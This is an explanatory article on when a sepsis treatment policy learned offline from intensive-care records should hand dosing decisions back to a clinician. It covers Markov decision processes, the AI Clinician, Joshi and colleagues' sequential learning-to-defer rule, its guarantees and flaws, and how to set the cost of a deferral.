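# When a treatment policy learned from patient records should defer to a clinician

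## Treatment policies learned from records, and the idea of handing decisions back

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each condition a patient may be in. Clinicians follow such rules through training and habit. Researchers can also compute one from hospital records of past patients' monitor readings, laboratory results, treatments and outcomes. A computed policy may choose better than clinicians for some patients and worse for others, so researchers have proposed pairing it with a second rule that determines, for each decision, whether the computer or the clinician chooses. The study of these second rules is called learning to defer. It began with programs that make predictions, where the problem is much simpler than at a bedside.

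### Sepsis dosing as a decision problem

Much of this research concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. In the international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year. Blood pressure falls in sepsis because the vessels widen, the heart muscle weakens and fluid leaks out of the circulation (*Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, 2026). Clinicians mainly treat this with intravenous fluid, which refills the vessels, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten them. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

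It is still unclear how much of each to give. The 2026 guideline suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. For patients who still need help after that, the guideline panel could not recommend either a generous or a sparing approach, according to *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*. The review *Sepsis* cites two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, that found no significant difference in deaths between fluid strategies. These average results are compatible with some patients needing more fluid and others less, and a policy fitted to the individual patient is supposed to make use of such differences.

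*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, was an influential early attempt to learn a sepsis treatment policy from patient records. They developed the policy, called the AI Clinician, on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. On a scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, but nobody had yet used it to treat a patient.

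Komorowski and colleagues' set-up has the parts that nearly every later system shares. The *state* is the patient's recorded condition. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks, described each block by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory values, and sorted the blocks into 750 clusters, each of which counts as one state. The *action* is the treatment for the block, one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. *medR* (2026) applies the same grid to newer records. The *transition probabilities*, T(s′|s,a), give the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a will be in state s′ four hours later. The *reward*, R, scores the result, here +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies and nothing in between. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At their setting of 0.99, a death three days (eighteen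 blocks) away counts at about 83 percent of its full weight.

Together these parts form a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. This assumption holds only roughly for real patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid dosing, describes its recorded state as only a pragmatic approximation of the patient's true state.

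A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy computed from records is the learned policy, π_tar, and what clinicians do is the expert policy, π_0. The *value* of a policy in a state is the total reward to expect from there onward by following it:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, a state's value is the average of the reward on reaching the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there, with each dose weighted by how likely the policy is to choose it and each next state by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a patient with low blood pressure will move either to a state worth 80 or to one worth −20. If more fluid leads to the better state 60 percent of the time, giving fluid is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40. If more vasopressor leads there 70 percent of the time, giving vasopressor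 is worth 50. The value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards is written Q(s,a). To find the best policy, the AI Clinician's algorithm started with a random one, computed these values, switched every state to its highest-valued action, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

### Learning without experiments, and where it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that solves problems of this form, normally works by trial and error. If a game-playing program overrates a move it has never made, it will try the move, lose, and lower its estimate. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls this kind of live exploration "neither feasible nor ethical" in intensive care. *Offline* reinforcement learning therefore uses a fixed set of past records and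 runs no new trials on patients.

The drawback is that errors stay uncorrected. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the algorithm assigns a very high value to a rarely given treatment because no data contradict it. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by excluding any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the records, which limits the policy to doses that clinicians actually use.

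Even so, the data are sparse. With 750 states and 25 actions, the policy needs estimates for 18,750 combinations. The 13,666 training admissions supply at most 18 blocks each, or about 246,000 in all. That would be about 13 per combination if clinicians spread their choices evenly, but they don't, so common combinations have plenty of records and unusual ones only a handful. Picking the dose with the highest estimate adds to the problem, because it tends to favour doses whose estimates are too high by chance.

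This is one reason why a policy can be better on average and worse in particular states. The average is a sum over patients, and gains in common states can hide losses in rare ones. A policy that adds 2 points of value for nine patients in ten and takes away 8 from the tenth still comes out 1 point ahead. (Nor is the average gain a given. In one sepsis comparison, *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), the clinicians scored −5.59 and the best learned policy −5.33, but the other policies in the table scored between −5.88 and −6.69.)

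Moving a policy to another hospital can do the same damage even when data are plentiful. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, start with a policy that works well across several institutions and is then used at a new site, where the patients differ or change over time and the clinicians follow a slightly different protocol. Regulation may forbid refitting the policy to the new site, but records from that site can still show where the unchanged policy is safe to use.

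The studies also define the reward differently. The AI Clinician gives the same +100 for a survivor who leaves hospital on dialysis as for one who recovers fully. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a running reward built on the SOFA score, a standard count of how badly the organs are failing, suits a sequence of treatments better than the final outcome alone. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) bases its reward on the SOFA score and blood lactate, then adds 15 points for survival or subtracts 15 for death. The diffusion-model study rewards a low SOFA score at the next step and sets γ at 0.7, so a reward eighteen steps away counts for less than 0.2 percent of its full value. Because these rewards set different goals, they may favour different doses.

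Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because clinicians were no longer aiming for survival in those cases and the algorithm would have learned spurious lessons from them. That was sensible for training, but a deployed system also encounters such patients, and its reward for survival doesn't match the goal of their care.

### Deferral in prediction

The idea that a program should sometimes decline to answer dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow studied it for machines that read printed characters. The usual method since then has been to assign a fixed penalty to each refusal, regardless of what happens to the refused case, so that the program answers only when it is confident enough.

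Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model either predicts or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to a human who may have information the model lacks. They count the model's loss (its error) where the model answers and the human's loss where the human does, whereas the older method applied a fixed penalty to every PASS. In their example, a program that detects skin cancer does badly on melanomas without pigment. The older method would pass all such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that the fixed penalty is the special case in which the human does equally well on every example.

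Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the best possible rule for classification is to defer when the expert's chance of being right, given the case, is at least as high as the probability of the model's top answer. They also allow a penalty for asking the expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the general rule, which is to defer when the expert is expected to reduce the loss by more than the penalty. If the model is right 80 percent of the time on cases like this one and the expert 90 percent, the expected reduction is 0.10, so the system should defer if the penalty is 0.05 but not if it is 0.15.

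Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model of limited capacity can be less accurate on cases the expert handles well and more accurate on the rest. A hospital that receives a finished treatment policy can learn only the deferral rule.

Most work in 2026 drops the assumption that the expert performs consistently and is always available. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. They let the deferral rule depend on the time and on the expert's recent record. On chest X-rays, this raised the area under the ROC curve, an accuracy measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to about 0.837. However, the radiologist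 was simulated, with deliberately exaggerated fatigue. In a separate experiment on labelling everyday images, most of the gain came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert behaved as in training.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, go further and let the set of available experts change while the system learns during use, with feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue in which each deferred question waits behind earlier ones. Their rule therefore requires a larger expected benefit from deferring when another case would add more to the penalty for waiting. In their set-up, only deferred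 questions reveal the correct answer, so a system that overestimates its accuracy early on stops deferring and never gets the answers it needs to correct the estimate. To avoid this, their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy. The theory is now fairly mature, but it deals with answering questions.

### What changes when the answer is a treatment

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues explicitly assume that obtaining an expert's answer does not change the outcome, "as when a forecast does not affect the weather". Much of this literature makes the same assumption without stating it. A related paper on forecasting, *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), contrasts its problem, where the assumption also holds, with deferral as control, where the choice of who decides does change what happens.

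Treatment is a control problem, in which the patient's next state depends on the present state and on the intervention. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that simulate patients, puts this dependence at the centre of its definition. For example, if at eight in the evening the learned policy would raise a septic patient's norepinephrine and the clinician would give a litre of fluid, the patient's state at midnight will depend on which treatment was given. A rule based only on the next few hours can approve a dose that leaves the patient worse off two days later, which is why Joshi and colleagues call the earlier methods myopic. A system that acts at eight and defers at midnight also hands the clinician a patient it has already treated, so the rule has to compare deferring now with deferring later.

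Treatment records also provide poorer evidence than diagnostic records for comparing a program with a clinician. A researcher who has an X-ray, the true diagnosis and the radiologist's reading can score both the radiologist and the program on the same case. A treatment record contains the dose the patient received and what followed, but not what would have followed a different dose. Past outcomes therefore show fairly directly how clinicians did, while researchers have to infer the learned policy's results from patients who happened to receive the doses it would have chosen, and those patients may have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded.

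### Three ways to divide the work

People use "deferral" loosely for arrangements that differ in who makes the decision. In the arrangement that Joshi and colleagues study, the system sets the dose for each block of time unless a deferral rule, based on the patient's state and the time, assigns that block to the clinician. The patient's course therefore depends on a mixture of the learned policy and the expert policy. If the rule fails to defer when it should, the patient can receive a bad dose that no clinician has checked.

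Komorowski and colleagues intended the AI Clinician to suggest a dose and leave the decision to the physician. Mozannar and Sontag call this the reverse setting, because the human accepts or rejects the machine's answer and no learned rule decides which cases go to the human. The treatment a patient receives therefore depends on which suggestions the clinician follows, and this cannot be calculated from the learned policy alone.

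A system can also leave the clinician in charge and display a suggestion only when some condition holds, for instance when the expected gain is large and enough similar patients received the suggested dose. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review about heart-support devices, recommends that a policy abstain where past practice offers no such support. The calculation can be the same as in a system that acts and defers, but errors have different consequences. If the system fails to show a suggestion it should have shown, the patient still gets ordinary care, and if it shows a wrong one, the clinician can still reject it. Because the clinician has to make every decision, this arrangement saves none of the labour that a system acting on its own would save.

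## Comparing the value of deferring now with the value of waiting

*Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proposes a rule, called Sequential Learning-to-Defer, for when a system that sets doses on its own should hand a decision to a clinician. A 2022 revision by Joshi and colleagues defines the rule more carefully. The method leaves the learned policy unchanged. For every patient state and every step of the stay, it estimates how much the patient would gain if the clinician took over now instead of one step later.

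### The two values

At step t of a stay that lasts T steps, either the clinician or the learned policy chooses the treatment for a patient in state s. The same choice comes up at every later step, so treatment from t+1 onward follows the mixture policy, in which the clinician acts at some steps and the learned policy acts at the rest. The *value of deferring*, V_defer(s,t), is the expected total reward if the clinician acts at step t and the mixture policy is followed afterward. The *value of waiting*, V_wait(s,t), is the expected total reward if the learned policy acts at step t instead, again followed by the mixture policy. This is called waiting because a system that doesn't defer now can still defer at the next step.

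Let g(s,t) stand for the deferral rule, which equals 1 where the system defers and 0 where it doesn't. Let r(s,a) be the reward for giving treatment a in state s, and P_t(s′|s,a) the chance that the patient then moves to state s′. (P_t replaces the earlier symbol T for transition probabilities, since T now counts steps, and the subscript allows the probabilities to change during the stay.) The values obey these Bellman equations, which express the value at one step through the values at the next:

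Q(s,a,t) = r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_t(s′|s,a) V_mix(s′,t+1)

V_defer(s,t) = Σ_a π_0(a|s) Q(s,a,t)

V_wait(s,t) = Σ_a π_tar(a|s) Q(s,a,t)

V_mix(s,t) = V_defer(s,t) if g(s,t) = 1, and V_wait(s,t) if g(s,t) = 0

After the last step, V_mix is zero because no reward can follow. The 2022 version has no discount factor, so a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

The quantity Q(s,a,t) is the value of giving treatment a now and leaving the rest to the mixture. It appears in both V_defer and V_wait, which differ only in how likely each treatment is. The value gap is therefore

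Δ(s,t) = V_defer(s,t) − V_wait(s,t) = Σ_a [π_0(a|s) − π_tar(a|s)] Q(s,a,t)

If the clinician and the learned policy would give the same dose, the gap is zero and the system doesn't defer, however ill the patient is. A ward that used this kind of rule would therefore still need a separate alarm for deterioration.

Joshi and colleagues defer only where the gap exceeds the deferral cost c, a constant in the same units as the reward.

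### A worked example

Suppose that either choice earns a reward of 1 at this step. The learned policy's dose leaves the patient unstable with probability 0.4, and the clinician's dose does so with probability 0.1. A stable patient is then worth 10 and an unstable one 2. (All the numbers are invented.)

V_wait = 1 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.8

V_defer = 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2

Deferring now is worth 2.4 more than waiting. Both choices have the same immediate reward, so a myopic rule would not favor deferring. The difference comes entirely from the next step, where the clinician's dose lowers the risk of instability by 0.3 and each avoided case is worth 8.

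Now suppose that the system would hand an unstable patient to the clinician at the next step, and that such a patient would then be worth 6 instead of 2. Waiting is now worth 1 + 6 + 2.4 = 9.4 and deferring 1 + 9 + 0.6 = 10.6. The gap shrinks by half, to 1.2, because a later deferral could partly undo the harm that deferring now helps prevent. With c at 1.5, the system would defer in the original case but wait in this one. A method that ignored later deferrals would call the clinician too early here. The gap would instead widen if later help from the clinician did more for stable patients than for unstable ones.

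Joshi and colleagues call their rule pre-emptive, and they state as a corollary that it defers at the earliest time the condition for deferring holds. Any rule that applies a threshold at every step does the same. Their rule is pre-emptive in a useful sense because the values it compares cover the rest of the patient's stay, so the condition can hold while the patient still looks well. The corollary does not guarantee that the first deferral comes early enough to prevent harm.

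### Allowing for uncertain dynamics

The example takes the probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 as known, but in practice they are estimated from records, and Joshi and colleagues treat them as uncertain. They start with a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and update it with the records. The result is a *posterior*, which gives more weight to probabilities that fit the records better. For discrete states they use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. If 6 of 10 patients stabilised on some dose, and the prior treated all chances as equally likely, the posterior puts the true chance between about 0.3 and 0.8. If 600 of 1,000 stabilised, the range narrows to about 0.57 to 0.63.

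One draw from the posterior gives a complete set of transition probabilities and rewards, and so a complete model of how patients respond. The gap differs from one sampled model to the next. Joshi and colleagues' full rule is to defer when the probability that the gap exceeds c is itself greater than a threshold τ:

g(s,t) = 1 if Pr(Δ(s,t) > c) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The algorithm takes the learned policy, the expert policy and the records of the new hospital, and proceeds as follows.

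1. Compute the posterior over transition probabilities and rewards separately for each step of the stay.
2. Set g(s,t) to 0 everywhere, which is a rule that never defers.
3. Draw K models from the posterior. Joshi and colleagues use K = 200.
4. Go to the last step. For each state, compute V_defer and V_wait in each of the K models.
5. Find the share of models in which V_defer − c is greater than V_wait. If the share exceeds τ, set g to 1 for that state and step.
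6. Move back one step, use the updated rule to work out V_mix, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the first step of the stay is done.

Joshi and colleagues run this backward pass on five bootstraps, which are samples drawn with replacement from the records. The value of acting now depends on who will act later, so the pass computes the rule for every later step before it reaches step t.

The K sampled models have different transition probabilities but share one deferral rule, so the same states go to the clinician in all of them. Nobody at the bedside knows which model is closest to the truth, so the system can't plan to defer at midnight only in the models where that is a good idea.

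In the example, suppose that five sampled models give gaps of 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.5. With c = 1, four of the five gaps exceed the cost, so the estimated probability is 0.8. The system defers if τ is 0.5 but not if τ is 0.9. The higher τ is, the more probable it must be that the clinician's benefit exceeds the cost before the system defers. At τ = 0, one model out of 200 with a gap above the cost is enough, and at τ = 1 the system never defers, since no share can exceed 1. The best settings in Joshi and colleagues' experiments had τ at 0.2 or 0.4, so the system could defer even when the clinician's benefit would probably not cover the cost.

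Five models would be too few in practice. If the true probability is 0.4, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.22 with five models and 0.035 with 200. With 200 models, only states close to the threshold can be misclassified by chance.

More sampling can't make up for having too few records, though, and estimating each step separately leaves fewer records for each estimate. Joshi and colleagues do this to avoid assuming how the dynamics change over time. The AI Clinician had roughly 13 blocks for each combination of state and dose. Split over 18 steps, that would be less than one block per step, so the posterior would mostly reflect the prior. Joshi and colleagues' own problems with discrete states had only 8 and 13 states. For continuous measurements such as viral load, they replace the table of probabilities with normal distributions, which need less data but fit only if patients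 vary in that way.

The published versions differ in ways that affect implementation. The 2021 definition compares the value of the learned policy with the value of deferring and has no symbol for the mixture, although a remark explains that the estimates allow for later deferrals. The inequality in the printed algorithm is also reversed, so a literal implementation would call the clinician where the learned policy does better. The 2022 revision corrects both the definition and the inequality, but it still subtracts c only from the deferral under consideration and leaves it out of the value of later steps.

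### What the comparison guarantees

If the dynamics are known and c is 0, the share of models is either 0 or 1, τ has no effect, and the system defers exactly when V_defer is greater than V_wait. The mixture is then at least as good as either the learned policy or the clinician alone, in every state as well as on average.

The proof that the mixture is at least as good as both the clinician alone and the learned policy alone works backward from the end of the stay. After the last step every policy has value zero, so the claim is true there. Next, we assume it is true at step t+1 and compare deferring at step t with leaving the clinician in charge for the rest of the stay. The clinician acts at step t either way, so the immediate reward and the chances of reaching each next state are the same. From t+1 onward the mixture is worth at least as much as the clinician alone, by assumption, so V_defer(s,t)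 is at least the value of the clinician alone. By the same reasoning, V_wait(s,t) is at least the value of the learned policy alone. The mixture takes the larger of V_defer and V_wait, so it is at least as good as both policies at step t, and the argument repeats down to step 1.

The same induction shows that no other way of dividing the steps by state and time does better. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, had already used this kind of recursion to find the best rule for switching control of a car between a program and a driver. Their state also records who was in control at the previous step, so that each switch can have its own penalty.

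The mixture can be far better than either policy alone. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one policy always moves right and another always moves left. Each soon reaches a dead end and collects a total reward of at most 2, however long the episode. Switching between them collects 1 at every step, or 18 in an episode of 18 steps. But a mixture can only give treatments that the clinician or the learned policy would have given, so if both choose badly in some state, no deferral rule will help in that state.

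When c is positive, the system defers to the clinician only where the gap is greater than c, so the mixture still can't do worse than the learned policy alone. The guarantee relative to the clinician is weaker, because the system may miss a gain of up to c at each step. Over T steps, it can do worse than the clinician alone by up to Tc, or 18 points when c = 1 and T = 18.

Max-following is an apparently simpler method. At each step, it estimates how the patient would do if the clinician stayed in charge until discharge and how they would do if the learned policy did, then follows whichever is better. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, prove that max-following also does at least as well as each policy alone. Its weakness, as they point out, is that each estimate is made as if one policy will handle all the remaining steps, although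 the choice can be made again at the next step. Hussing and colleagues show how much reward this can lose. In one of their examples, which has three policies, the best route earns H − 2 over H steps but needs two of the policies in turn. Each of those two earns nothing on its own, so max-following takes a tiny reward elsewhere and then earns nothing more. Joshi and colleagues' comparison would find the better route because its values already include the later switch.

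In practice the gaps are estimated, and errors in the estimates can reduce the value the system achieves. Suppose every estimated gap is within ε of the true one, again with c = 0. The system makes a wrong choice only when the estimated and true gaps fall on opposite sides of zero. The true gap is then no larger than ε, so the mistake loses at most ε. Working backward again, if the steps after t lose at most (T − t)ε compared with the best rule, step t adds at most another ε. The loss over the whole stay is therefore at most Tε. Saketos and colleagues prove an exact version of this result for their queue of deferred questions, where the total loss equals the expected sum of the losses at the individual steps.

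Max-following lacks this protection. In another example from Hussing and colleagues, it earns slightly more than H − 2 when the values are exact, but an error of ε at the first state is enough to reduce the total to zero. Each policy followed alone is worth almost nothing from that state, so a tiny error changes which one looks better, and the later rewards depend on that choice. If the values include the effect of later switches between policies, the gap at that state is about H − 2, which is too large for a small error to reverse.

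However, the value of a mixture is harder to learn from records. No past patient was treated by the mixture, so researchers can't estimate its value by averaging outcomes and have to compute it from a model of the dynamics. Hussing and colleagues avoid needing a model by running their current mixture for some steps and observing where it leads. This is possible with the simulated robot arms in their experiments but not in an offline setting.

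The bound also depends on ε, and making ε small takes a lot of data. In the worked example, an error of 0.0625 in the difference between the two risks of instability shifts the gap by half a point. Being reasonably sure of that precision (two standard errors) would take about 340 patients in that state on each of the two treatments. The AI Clinician had about 13 blocks for each state and treatment. If ε is half a point at each of 18 steps, the loss is guaranteed to be no more than 9 points, which is acceptable on a scale from −100 to +100 only if the expected gain from the mixture is much larger. The actual loss is usually smaller, because it reaches the bound only if the system errs at every step and the true gap is as large as ε each time. But the bound assumes that the estimate is good in every state, and the estimate is likely to be worst in rarely recorded states.

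### Why the probability of a gap is a poor trigger

When the dynamics are uncertain, the system compares τ with the share of sampled models in which the gap exceeds the cost c. The flaw in this rule is that it ignores how far the gap exceeds c. Suppose that nine of ten sampled models give a gap of −1 and the tenth gives +50. The mean gap is (−9 + 50)/10 = +4.1, so on average the patient would gain a lot from a deferral. But with τ = 0.5 the system doesn't defer, because the gap exceeds c in only one model in ten.

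Lowering τ to 0.05 would fix this case but cause errors in others. If the tenth model gave +1.5 instead of +50, the mean gap would be −0.75 and deferring would be a mistake, but with c = 1 the share would still be one in ten, so no value of τ separates the two cases. The system can also make the opposite error. If nine models give +1.5 and one gives −50, the share is 0.9 and the system defers, although the clinician is expected to do worse by 3.65 points.

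Researchers have also met this problem in Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting of an expensive process in few trials. Harold Kushner suggested in 1964 running the next trial where an improvement is most probable. *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) explains that this amounts to a reward of 1 for any improvement, whatever its size. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes expected improvement, an alternative that Močkus and colleagues proposed in 1978, which considers both the probability and the size of an improvement. The tutorial calls this alternative somewhat more satisfying.

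A closer parallel is how health economists compare treatments whose costs and benefits are uncertain. According to *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve*, the option with the highest average net benefit may not be the one most likely to be best. In its example, one therapy ranked first in more than a quarter of simulations and fifth or worse in more than another quarter. Health economists usually choose by the average. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* sets out the steps: draw the model's parameters from their distribution, compute each treatment's net benefit for every draw, average the results for each treatment, and pick the treatment with the highest average.

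Sequential Learning-to-Defer could do the same with almost no extra work. It would average the K gaps it already computes and defer if the mean is greater than c, instead of counting how many gaps exceed c. Averaging fits the definition of value better, because value is already an average over what may happen to the patient, and uncertainty about the model is one more reason the outcome may vary.

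A more cautious criterion would be to defer whenever the largest gap among the sampled models exceeds c, to guard against cases where the learned policy does much worse than the clinician. The table applies all three criteria with c = 1.

| Gaps in the sampled models | Share above 1 | Mean gap | Largest gap | Defer at τ = 0.5? | Defer on the mean? | Defer on the largest gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
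| 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nine of −1, one of +50 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nine of +1.5, one of −50 | 0.9 | −3.65 | 1.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nine of −1, one of +1.5 | 0.1 | −0.75 | 1.5 | No | No | Yes |

Deferring on the largest gap means deferring every time, even in the third row, where the only large risk comes from the clinician. Under this criterion, the clinician is the safe choice by definition. A fairer version would compare the lowest value of deferring in any model with the lowest value of waiting. That could reverse the decision in the third row, but a single unlucky draw would still determine the outcome.

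*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) notes that other researchers have found methods focused on such extremes too conservative. It describes a milder measure, conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen fraction of the worst possibilities. It also describes a proposal to blend this average with the overall mean. In the table, giving equal weight to the mean and the largest gap would produce the same decisions as using the mean alone. With more weight on the largest gap, the system would also defer in the fourth row.

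Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues do the opposite and plan with the most favourable model their data allow. Their program learns while it operates, so data from later drives will correct the model if it is too optimistic. A program that learns only from fixed records gets no new data to correct this error.

The probability has some advantages over the mean. One absurd model among 200 can shift the mean a lot but hardly affects the share of models that determines the probability. A clinician may also find "an 80 percent chance that you would do better" easier to use than a gap of 2.4 points on an artificial scale. If the gaps follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability criterion is the mean criterion with an allowance for uncertainty. At τ = 0.5 the system defers when m exceeds c, as it does under the mean criterion. At τ = 0.2 it defers when m exceeds c − 0.84σ,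 so it defers more readily where the models disagree. This is sensible, and it may be why low thresholds did well in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

Lopsided distributions cause the problem, and they are likely where deaths are rare and records few. Suppose ten patients received a dose and none died. If the prior gives every death rate equal weight, the posterior mean is about 8 percent, but there is still a one in ten chance that the rate is above 19 percent. The dose would be fairly safe in most sampled models and very dangerous in a few, much as in the second row of the table. The mean gap is therefore the better default. The share of models above c is still useful to report with it, because if a mean of 4.1 depends on one model in ten, that model is worth checking.

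### The clinician after a handover

V_defer depends on what the clinician will do after the system defers. Joshi and colleagues assume "strict adherence" to π_0, meaning that the clinician chooses treatments in each state with the same probabilities as in the records. They write that the method can handle some deviation, and they leave larger deviations to future work.

In the worked example, the gap was 2.4 because the clinician's dose left only 10 percent of patients unstable. If clinicians who take over from the system leave 25 percent unstable, the gap falls to 1.2. With c = 1, deferring is worthwhile only if they leave fewer than 27.5 percent unstable.

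One reason it could rise is that clinicians in the records mostly treated patients whom they or their colleagues had treated all along, whereas after a deferral they take over a patient mid-course, following doses that somebody else chose. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues make the parallel assumption that drivers don't change how they drive because control has just switched to them. They say their results can be adapted if the change is smooth enough.

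The value of deferring also depends on the clinician's workload. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise existing methods for treating human performance as fixed, and add the person's accumulated workload to the state. The same could be done here, but it would multiply the number of states by the number of workload levels, and hospital records would have to show how busy the clinician was. It would also make the calculation circular in a new way, because each deferral adds to the clinician's workload, which affects the value of later deferrals.

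The call may also fail to reach anyone in time. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) similarly compares the expected future cost under human and machine control, but assumes that a human's attempt to take over succeeds only with some probability. If an unanswered call leaves the learned policy in charge, the expected benefit of deferring is the gap multiplied by the chance of an answer. With a gap of 2.4 and a 0.4 chance of an answer, the expected benefit is 0.96, which no longer exceeds a cost of 1.

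Clinicians may also do better after a deferral than they did in the records, because they know the case needs attention and may think longer or ask a colleague. To encourage this, Joshi and colleagues propose showing the clinician how uncertain the prediction is, so that the clinician can depart from usual practice in unusual cases. In their 2021 version, they also suggest estimating V_defer from how clinicians would really treat the patient. But a clinician who departs from usual practice is no longer following π_0, so the computed gap would be too low where the departure helps and too high where it does harm.

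Even if clinicians' behaviour doesn't change, the formula can give a wrong estimate of how well they will do. It averages over the doses that clinicians gave in state s as though they had chosen those doses at random. A doctor who gives more fluid to one patient than to another with the same recorded state may have seen something that isn't in the data (a form of confounding), and so may get better results than the formula predicts.

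## What a deferral costs

The sequential rule calls the clinician when the value gap is greater than the deferral cost c, so c largely determines how often the system calls. A call takes a clinician's time, interrupts another task and draws attention away from other patients. The patient may also have to wait for the decision. Joshi and colleagues use the same c for everyone, but a half-hour wait may do nothing to a stable patient and seriously harm one in shock, so the effect of the delay belongs in V_defer rather than in c.

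### Putting time and survival on one scale

Since c has the same units as the reward, its meaning depends on the reward scale. On the AI Clinician's scale, from −100 for death to +100 for survival, one point is worth half a percentage point of survival (ignoring the discount). With c = 1, the system calls the clinician only if the clinician would raise the chance of survival by more than 0.5 percentage points. At that threshold, it takes 200 calls to save one life, or about 33 hours of work at ten minutes a call. With c = 0.1, it would take 2,000 calls and 333 hours. On a scale from −15 for death to +15 for survival, c = 1 corresponds to 3.3 percentage points, so a value of c can't be copied to a system with a different reward.

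Costs and benefits can also be measured in money. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which a provider can take on two patients a day to prevent them from returning to the emergency department. The net benefit is the savings from prevented readmissions minus the provider's cost, such as wages. That may be enough for a hospital's budget, but the savings don't measure what staying well is worth to the patient. Wages also leave out any harm to other patients who go untreated while the provider answers a call.

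Somebody therefore has to decide how many hours of clinicians' time to spend per life saved. Joshi and colleagues leave c to domain experts who understand the risks. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to decision thresholds built into diagnostic AI, because patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed diagnoses. Their objection applies strongly to the reward, since some patients would not value survival on dialysis as highly as full recovery. It applies less well to c, because much of the burden of a call falls on other patients, who lose the clinician's time. A patient who could set c to zero would get a clinician for every tiny gain. It seems reasonable for patients' values to shape the reward, and for the hospital to set c openly with its clinicians, because it is responsible for everyone on the ward.

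Joshi and colleagues did not measure c, the cost of a call. They tried eleven values from 0 to 10 and reported results for the best one, which was 0.01 in two of their problems and 0.5 in the other two. The rewards they reported exclude this cost. If the estimates were exact, no setting could beat c = 0, because calling for every gain, however small, would give the highest reward. Their settings therefore don't show what c should be on a ward.

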